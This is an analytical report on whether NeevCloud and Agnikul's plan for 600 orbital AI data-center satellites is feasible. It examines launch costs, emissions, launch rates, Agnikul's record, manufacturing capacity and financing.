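Economists Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli compared more than 6,740 launches since 1960, Outlook Business reported. They estimated that reaching low orbit at the end of 2025 cost an average of $13,302 per kilogram in India and $3,225 in the United States. India was the most expensive of the six markets they studied, although its space program is known for being frugal. Terzi and Nicoli attributed the high cost to India's small rockets, which spread their fixed costs over little payload. A rocket needs guidance, a launchpad, a control team and safety checks whether it carries 300 kg or 20 tonnes.

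They also found that since 2010 only the United States and Europe had clearly reduced costs as they gained experience. Google's projection depends on that kind of learning. If Agnikul started at $11,000 per kilogram and matched SpaceX's 20 percent reduction per doubling from its first launch, its price would fall to about $1,400 by the 600th launch, still seven times Google's target.

Agnikul's plans to reuse its rockets could lower costs, but reuse benefits small rockets less than big ones, because landing equipment and spare propellant take up a larger share of a small rocket's mass.

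Size also limits what a satellite can carry. At Turyshev's 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, a satellite that could run SpaceX's planned 72-GPU computer at about 120 kW would weigh 4 to 7 tonnes, more than 13 times the mass Agnikul offered on its spring schedule. NeevCloud would have to spread the same power over many satellites. Each would need its own radio, flight computer and pointing system, which would add weight and cost per kilowatt.

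### What could justify the expense

Fifteen kilowatts can run about 12 H100 GPUs, including their share of the server's power. If NeevCloud rented them out for ordinary computing at ground prices of $2 to $3 an hour each, it would earn $200,000 to $300,000 a year if customers used every hour. Over five years that is $1 million to $1.5 million, which might cover the cost of the satellite but not a $4 million launch. NeevCloud would probably earn less from its small chips, since they can't run large models.

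Customers pay much more for computing that comes with a camera in orbit. TakeMe2Space charges about $200 for one trip around the Earth on a satellite whose payload gets only 120 watts. If it sold all 15 orbits a day, it would earn $1.1 million a year, several times as much as NeevCloud with less than a hundredth of the power. It will sell far fewer, because few customers want pictures of empty ocean and the satellite's solar panels can't support full power all day. But the comparison shows that customers are paying mostly for the satellite's position and pictures, and that computing is a small part of the price.

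Turyshev reaches the same conclusion on engineering grounds. He considers orbital computing credible where it processes data already in space, or where it adds a computer to a communications satellite that someone has already paid for. General computing for people on the ground would need very low launch and building costs, long-lived satellites and jobs that send little data. His examples include rendering films and running large simulations, where users can wait for the results. NeevCloud, by contrast, has advertised fast replies to many users.

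The best commercial case for NeevCloud's satellite is therefore image analysis for customers who need results quickly, such as a navy looking for ships. A government might also pay several times the ground price for a computer that works beyond the reach of foreign networks. Either buyer would compare the satellite with other ways of getting the same information, and the price of electricity would hardly matter.

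If Agnikul is launching anyway, $1 million is a modest price to learn from the first flight whether the converted stage can run computers. A successful test could also bring it customers with other equipment to fly, but it wouldn't show that the next 600 satellites would make money.

### Carbon emissions

Sen told Computer Weekly that the companies are "clear-eyed about the launch footprint" and that launches use up resources nobody can recover. He said Agnikul's design partly offsets this by reusing hardware that would otherwise become debris. Reusing the stage saves the metal that part of a satellite's frame would need, but the rocket burns the same amount of propellant.

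Ohs and colleagues (2025), in *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit*, developed a calculator called ESpaS that adds up the emissions from making a computer, launching it, running it and letting it burn up on reentry. They found that data center work causes significantly more emissions in orbit than on Earth. Extending a mission spreads the emissions over more computing, which helps most when the original mission is short.

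In *Orbital AI Computing*, Sarwar, Jiang and Chen (2026) applied the calculator to two AI systems over five years, an Nvidia server with eight H100 GPUs and a 60-watt Jetson module closer to what NeevCloud could use. The table gives emissions per kilowatt-hour in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

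| System | Orbit, launched on Falcon 9 | Orbit, launched on Starship | Ground, solar power and batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 10.2 kW | 198 g | 162 g | 34 g |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 60 W | 266 g | 216 g | 34 g |

Launch and reentry account for 22.6 tonnes for the H100 server on a Falcon 9. The gap between orbit and ground may be wider than the table shows. The server's total of 134 tonnes in orbit, divided by the electricity it would use at full power for five years, is about 300 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 198. The same calculation for the ground figure gives the published 34. The estimates also leave out the chassis, power equipment and assembly, which could add 20 to 30 percent to manufacturing emissions.

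The comparison depends most on how the data center on the ground is powered. Sarwar and colleagues compare orbit with a site that runs on its own solar panels and batteries, but most data centers use the grid. India's grid, which relies heavily on coal, emits about 700 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than any of the orbital figures.

In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by comparing orbit with natural gas. They estimated that launching a 10 kg, 2 kW unit on a Falcon 9 would emit about 630 kg of carbon dioxide, while powering it with gas would emit roughly 8,000 kg a year. They counted only the fuel burned during launch and noted that making the propellant and releasing water vapor at high altitude would add to the warming.

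Their unit is also extremely light. At Turyshev's 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, it would weigh 68 to 118 kg, and its launch would emit 4 to 7 tonnes, which is still less than running it on gas power for a year. A long-lived satellite can therefore emit less carbon than fossil power, but solar panels and batteries on the ground emit even less and cost far less than orbit.

NeevCloud's emissions per kilowatt-hour depend heavily on how long its satellites last. Sarwar and colleagues' figures imply that launch and reentry emit about 173 kg for each kilogram of hardware, or 60 tonnes for a 350 kg satellite. Over a three-month first flight, that is 1,800 to 3,000 grams per kilowatt-hour, well above the Indian grid's emissions. The satellite would have to run for about eight months at full power, or 13 months if it worked only in sunlight, to avoid as much carbon as its launch and reentry produced.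 Over five years, launch and reentry would add 90 to 150 grams per kilowatt-hour, excluding emissions from making the satellite.

Those estimates are based on a Falcon 9. Small rockets usually burn more propellant for each kilogram they can carry. Rocket Lab's Electron burns roughly 40 kg, compared with 20 to 30 kg for a Falcon 9.

### Soot and reentry

A rocket's soot may do more harm than its carbon dioxide. Agnibaan burns kerosene and releases some of the resulting soot in the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out and it absorbs sunlight for years. Robert Ryan of University College London and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from rockets warms the atmosphere about 500 times as effectively as soot emitted near the ground. Sarwar and colleagues give a single total for launch and reentry without listing soot separately, and Bargatin and colleagues count only carbon dioxide. A small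 rocket emits little soot per flight, but NeevCloud's plan calls for a separate launch for every satellite and every replacement.

When a satellite reenters the atmosphere, the heat turns nitrogen in the air into nitrogen oxides, and burning aluminum leaves particles of aluminum oxide. Both can damage the ozone layer. José Ferreira and colleagues at the University of Southern California estimated in 2024 that a typical 250 kg satellite produces about 30 kg of these particles. At that rate, a 600 kg satellite, including the old rocket stage, would produce about 70 kg, and a fleet of 600 would leave about 43 tonnes in the upper atmosphere every three to five years. The stages would burn up after an ordinary launch too, so only part of this comes from the data centers. Scientists are still working out how much ozone such particles destroy, and carbon figures do not include that damage.

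## What it would take to launch 600

Each of NeevCloud's data centers needs its own upper stage, so 600 of them require 600 successful launches. Over three years, that is 200 launches a year, or one every 44 hours.

Reusing the first stage wouldn't reduce the number of upper stages Agnikul has to build. If each booster flew ten times, the company would need only 60 boosters, but still 600 upper stages. SpaceX has flown recovered boosters more than 650 times, according to *Into the Blue*, yet it still builds a new upper stage for every Falcon 9 launch.

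The launches also wouldn't end once the fleet was complete, because satellites wear out:

replacement launches per year = satellites in the fleet ÷ working life in years

If each satellite lasts three to five years, keeping 600 in service takes 120 to 200 launches a year. With a three-year life, the first satellites would fail just as the last ones reached orbit, so Agnikul would have to keep launching at the same rate to maintain the fleet.

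No country has launched 200 rockets into orbit in a year. The United States set the record in 2025 with 181 attempts, according to *Satellite statistics*, a database kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell. The total is 198 if it includes the 17 that the American company Rocket Lab launched from New Zealand. SpaceX made 170 of those attempts, according to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*. India made five attempts that year, Aviation Week reported.

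| Orbital launch attempts | 2025 | 2026, to 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| World | 329 | 286 |
| All American rockets | 198 | 163 |
| SpaceX | 170 | 132 |
| China | 92 | 89 |
| Rocket Lab's Electron | 18 | 20 |
| India | 5 | 4 |
| Agnikul | 0 | 0 |

Electron is the most frequently launched small rocket and the best guide to the launch rate Agnikul could hope for. It first reached orbit in January 2018 and had flown about 80 times by the end of 2025. If Agnikul reached orbit in 2027, matched that pace and gave every upper stage to NeevCloud, roughly 45 to 60 data centers would be working in 2035.

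### Agnikul's launch targets

Agnikul's own targets are well below 200 launches a year. The Agnikul Cosmos website lists an August 2025 article about the company's "vision to launch 50 rockets yearly by 2028". That December, Ravichandran told Das (2025) that the company would reach 12 to 15 launches a year within two years and hoped for 100 a year by 2030. In late March 2026, six weeks after the NeevCloud announcement, Agnikul was aiming for 25 to 30 a year once operations stabilized, according to an Economic Times report reposted by Infinity Compliance.

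The largest fleet a launch rate can sustain is that rate multiplied by a satellite's working life. The table's figures hold only if every launch succeeds and carries a NeevCloud data center.

| Launches a year | Agnikul's date for it | Time to make 600 launches | Largest fleet, with a life of 3–5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–15 | About the end of 2027 | 40–50 years | 36–75 |
| 25–30 | Once operations stabilize | 20–24 years | 75–150 |
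| 50 | 2028 | 12 years | 150–250 |
| 100 | 2030 | 6 years | 300–500 |
| 200 | None | 3 years | 600–1,000 |

Even at 100 launches a year, the fleet would never reach 600. Agnikul also wants to launch other companies' satellites, which would leave fewer rockets for NeevCloud. The company doesn't seem to have planned its production around 600 data centers. The strongest evidence is its March target, which it gave when the NeevCloud plan was already public.

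### Ways to need fewer launches

Most satellites share a rocket. Payload counted 4,517 satellites deployed in 2025 on 321 launches that reached orbit or came close, an average of 14 per launch. At that average, 600 satellites would take 43 launches.

NeevCloud could get a similar result by building ordinary satellites and buying space on a large rocket, as TakeMe2Space plans to do. A Falcon 9 can lift about 48 satellites of 450 kg each, so 13 launches would be enough by weight, or perhaps 20 to 30 if the folded panels and radiators take up too much room. But this would abandon both the converted upper stage, which is Agnikul's main contribution, and the use of an Indian rocket. Using ISRO's largest rocket, the LVM3, would at least keep the launches Indian. It can lift about 8 tonnes to low orbit, enough for 17 such satellites, so the fleet would take about 35 launches, but India launches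 only a handful of rockets of all types each year.

A larger Agnikul rocket could carry more computers on each stage. Cowboy Space is taking this approach, and six to nine of its planned 1-megawatt stages would match the power of NeevCloud's first 600 satellites. But with so few satellites, most places would have none overhead for much of the day. Also, no published payload figure for Agnikul's rockets exceeds 500 kg.

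The companies could also reach 600 by counting computer modules instead of satellites. Reports of the plan use both "units" and "satellites", and Vishwakarma's account allows for extra modules on the same stage. If a unit weighed 50 kg, a rocket with a 300 kg payload could carry six, and 600 units would need 100 launches. However, at Turyshev's 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, the fleet would have only 0.5 to 0.9 MW of computing, about a tenth of what 600 full-size satellites would provide. Neither company has publicly said whether it counts this way.

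A smaller fleet would be the simplest change. About 140 evenly spaced satellites at 500 km could keep at least one in view from everywhere on Earth. Replacing them would take 28 to 47 launches a year, and the low end of that range is close to Agnikul's March target. The companies have not said why they chose 600, and have not announced a smaller fleet or a move to other rockets.

### Agnikul's record

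Agnikul's only flight, on 30 May 2024, came after four unsuccessful attempts. The vehicle, SOrTeD ("suborbital technology demonstrator"), was 6.2 m tall, weighed 575 kg and had one stage and one engine.

Accounts differ on the height it was meant to reach. Some give 20 km, but the 8 km reported by The Express Tribune is a better fit for the flight plan, which put the highest point 89 seconds after liftoff and splashdown just over two minutes after it. Without air resistance, an object falls from a height h in a time

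t = √(2h / g)

where g is 9.8 m/s². A fall from 8 km takes 40 seconds, which puts splashdown at 129 seconds. A fall from 20 km takes 64 seconds, and air resistance would lengthen it, so the vehicle couldn't have landed before 153 seconds. South First gives the length of the flight as 66 seconds, which probably refers to the powered part, since the engine's planned burn was 70 seconds.

Reaching a 500 km orbit takes about 400 times as much energy per kilogram as rising to 8 km. SOrTeD tested the engine, the steering and the launchpad. It couldn't test stage separation, engine ignition in a near-vacuum or several engines working together, all of which Agnibaan needs to reach orbit.

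Agnikul's delays predate the NeevCloud plan. Its founders originally hoped to launch their first rocket in 2021. After the 2024 test, Ravichandran expected a commercial orbital launch in "nine to twelve months", South First reported. On the current schedule, that launch will come at least 31 months after the test.

In ground tests, Agnikul fired three engines at once in February 2026 and tested Agnite, a metre-long booster engine that it prints as a single piece, in March, according to Business Today (2026). Moin SPM said the Agnite test showed the engines were ready for "multiple launches per quarter", but NeevCloud's plan requires 50 per quarter. In July, Agnikul still described Agnite as under development.

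The Chennai test unit that opened in September may be more important for the next flight. Business Standard reported that it can run a complete stage, with its engines and electronics, for as long as the stage would fire in a real mission. If the launch stays on its current schedule, Agnikul will have had four to nine months to use the unit.

The reusable rocket is at an earlier stage. The government's ₹200 crore is meant to take it from technology readiness level 4 "and above" to level 8, according to IANS. On this nine-point scale, level 4 usually means that parts work together in a laboratory, and level 8 usually means that the complete system has passed its tests and is ready for use.

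Reuse may increase Agnikul's launch rate less than the company hopes. Rocket Lab recovered several Electron boosters from the sea and reused an engine from one of them in 2023, but it increased its launch rate mainly by building new boosters.

### The odds for a new rocket

Agnikul's Indian rival Skyroot has already reached orbit. Its Vikram-1 rocket succeeded on its first attempt, on 18 July 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Skyroot Aerospace Achieves India’s First Private Orbital Launch* (2026). The rocket placed its payload in a 450 km orbit, within the altitude range NeevCloud wants.

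Vikram-1's flight is good evidence that an Indian startup can build an orbital rocket, but weaker evidence for Agnikul's technology. Vikram-1's main stages burn solid fuel, which needs no pumps, while Agnibaan relies on electric pumps. Electron also uses electric pumps, so the approach can work.

Even with its delays, Agnikul could reach orbit sooner after its suborbital test than Skyroot did. Skyroot took 44 months from its November 2022 test, while Agnikul would take 31 to 37 months if it launched successfully in the first half of 2027.

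Success on the first attempt is far from certain. Of the four small-rocket companies that made their first orbital attempts in 2025 and 2026, only Skyroot succeeded. Spectrum, built by Germany's Isar Aerospace, failed shortly after liftoff, according to Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*. Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends* also lists failed first flights by Australia's Gilmour Space and South Korea's Innospace. The first flights of earlier small rockets, including SpaceX's Falcon 1, Rocket Lab's Electron, Virgin Orbit's LauncherOne and Firefly's Alpha, failed too. Blue Origin's much larger New Glenn reached orbit on its first flight, after years of spending by its billionaire owner, Jeff Bezos.

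New rockets as a whole have a better record. Of the 14 new rockets and new versions that flew in 2026, up to 5 December, ten succeeded. But Skyroot was the only newcomer among their makers, and experience seems to make a large difference. Agnikul can draw on ISRO's experience through Somanath, so its chance of reaching orbit on the first attempt might be a third to a half. A data center trial is less likely to succeed than the launch, because the stage must also survive its conversion into a satellite.

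A failed first attempt could delay Agnikul by more than a year. Isar reached orbit on 5 September 2026, about 17 months after its failed first flight. If Agnikul took as long, its second attempt would come in the second half of 2028, or a little earlier.

Even an experienced company would struggle with reliability at 200 launches a year. About 97 percent of the world's orbital launches in 2026 succeeded. At that rate, Agnikul would lose six rockets a year, and if it stopped for a month to investigate each failure, it would be grounded for half the year. To fail only once a year, it would need a success rate of 99.5 percent. SpaceX has reached that rate with the Falcon 9, but only after hundreds of flights.

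### Factories and launchpads

The number of engines Agnikul's factory can finish in a year matters more than the time it takes to make one. Agnikul says it can make an engine in seven days, a process that traditionally takes months. NITI Aayog puts the factory's output at up to two engines a week, or about 100 a year. If each upper stage has one engine, 200 launches a year would require nearly four new engines a week for the upper stages alone.

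The boosters need engines too. If each had seven and flew ten times, Agnikul would need another 140 engines a year, for a total of 340. If it used each booster only once, the total would be 1,600.

High-pressure tanks could also limit production. Agnikul's second new unit in Chennai can make more than 10 a month, according to Business Standard. If every upper stage used only one tank, an output of 10 a month would support 120 launches a year, the minimum for maintaining a fleet of 600. Agnikul could add printers and production lines, and SpaceX's 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025 are evidence that a company can build upper stages at close to the required rate. But SpaceX took 15 years from the Falcon 9's first launch to reach that pace, and it has thousands of employees, while Agnikul has about 150 to 200.

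Agnikul would also need more launchpads. SpaceX flew those 165 missions from three pads, an average of 55 per pad. At that rate, Agnikul would need four pads, but it has only one, at Sriharikota. The pad is mobile, so the company could set up others elsewhere, but each site would need safety staff and regular closures of the surrounding sea and airspace.

### Paying for the fleet

At the companies' price of $1 million each, 600 satellites would cost $600 million. Launching them at $4 million each, the minimum Skyroot expects to earn per launch, would add $2.4 billion.

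Launches might become cheaper with practice. If Agnikul's first launch cost $4 million and it matched SpaceX's 20 percent cost reduction with each doubling of total launches, 600 launches would cost about $450 million. This is optimistic because it assumes that savings begin with the second launch and continue for the whole program.

| | Launches stay at $4 million | Launches become cheaper |
|---|---|---|
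| 600 satellites | $600 million | $600 million |
| 600 launches | $2.4 billion | $450 million |
| Total | $3 billion | About $1 billion |
| Replacements, per year | $600 million–1 billion | $180–300 million |

Agnikul had raised about $75.5 million by March 2026, according to the report on Infinity Compliance. That is 2.5 percent of the higher estimate, or about 7 percent of the lower one. The government's ₹200 crore adds $21 million, but it is for the reusable rocket. Business Today put the company's valuation at more than $500 million. This is what investors think the company is worth, not cash it can spend, though a higher valuation makes it easier to raise money by selling shares.

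The Tirupati plant would cost ₹510 crore (about $54 million), roughly 70 percent of what Agnikul had raised by March. The company would probably have to find new investors or borrow to build it, even before paying for any data centers. A successful first flight would help it raise money. *Getting Vikram-1 to orbit* (Kuthunur, 2026) reports that investors valued Skyroot at $1.1 billion before it had reached orbit.

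They may still hesitate to pay for hundreds of small rockets. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025) tracked 216 small launch vehicles and found that failures, delays and financial pressure had hurt many of their developers. ABL, a well-known American company, gave up launching satellites.

At ground rental prices, 600 satellites would earn $120 million to $180 million a year if customers used every hour. Even in the optimistic case, that would at most cover the cost of replacing worn-out satellites, leaving nothing to repay the original investment. To repay it, NeevCloud would have to charge several times the ground price.

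NeevCloud has acknowledged that it will need more capital after the first satellite. Its earlier plan for 40,000 GPUs at Indore was similarly large. The GPUs alone would have cost $1 billion to $1.2 billion, at $25,000 to $30,000 per chip. Without confirmation that a large cluster is running, that plan is little evidence that NeevCloud can finance and deliver the satellites.
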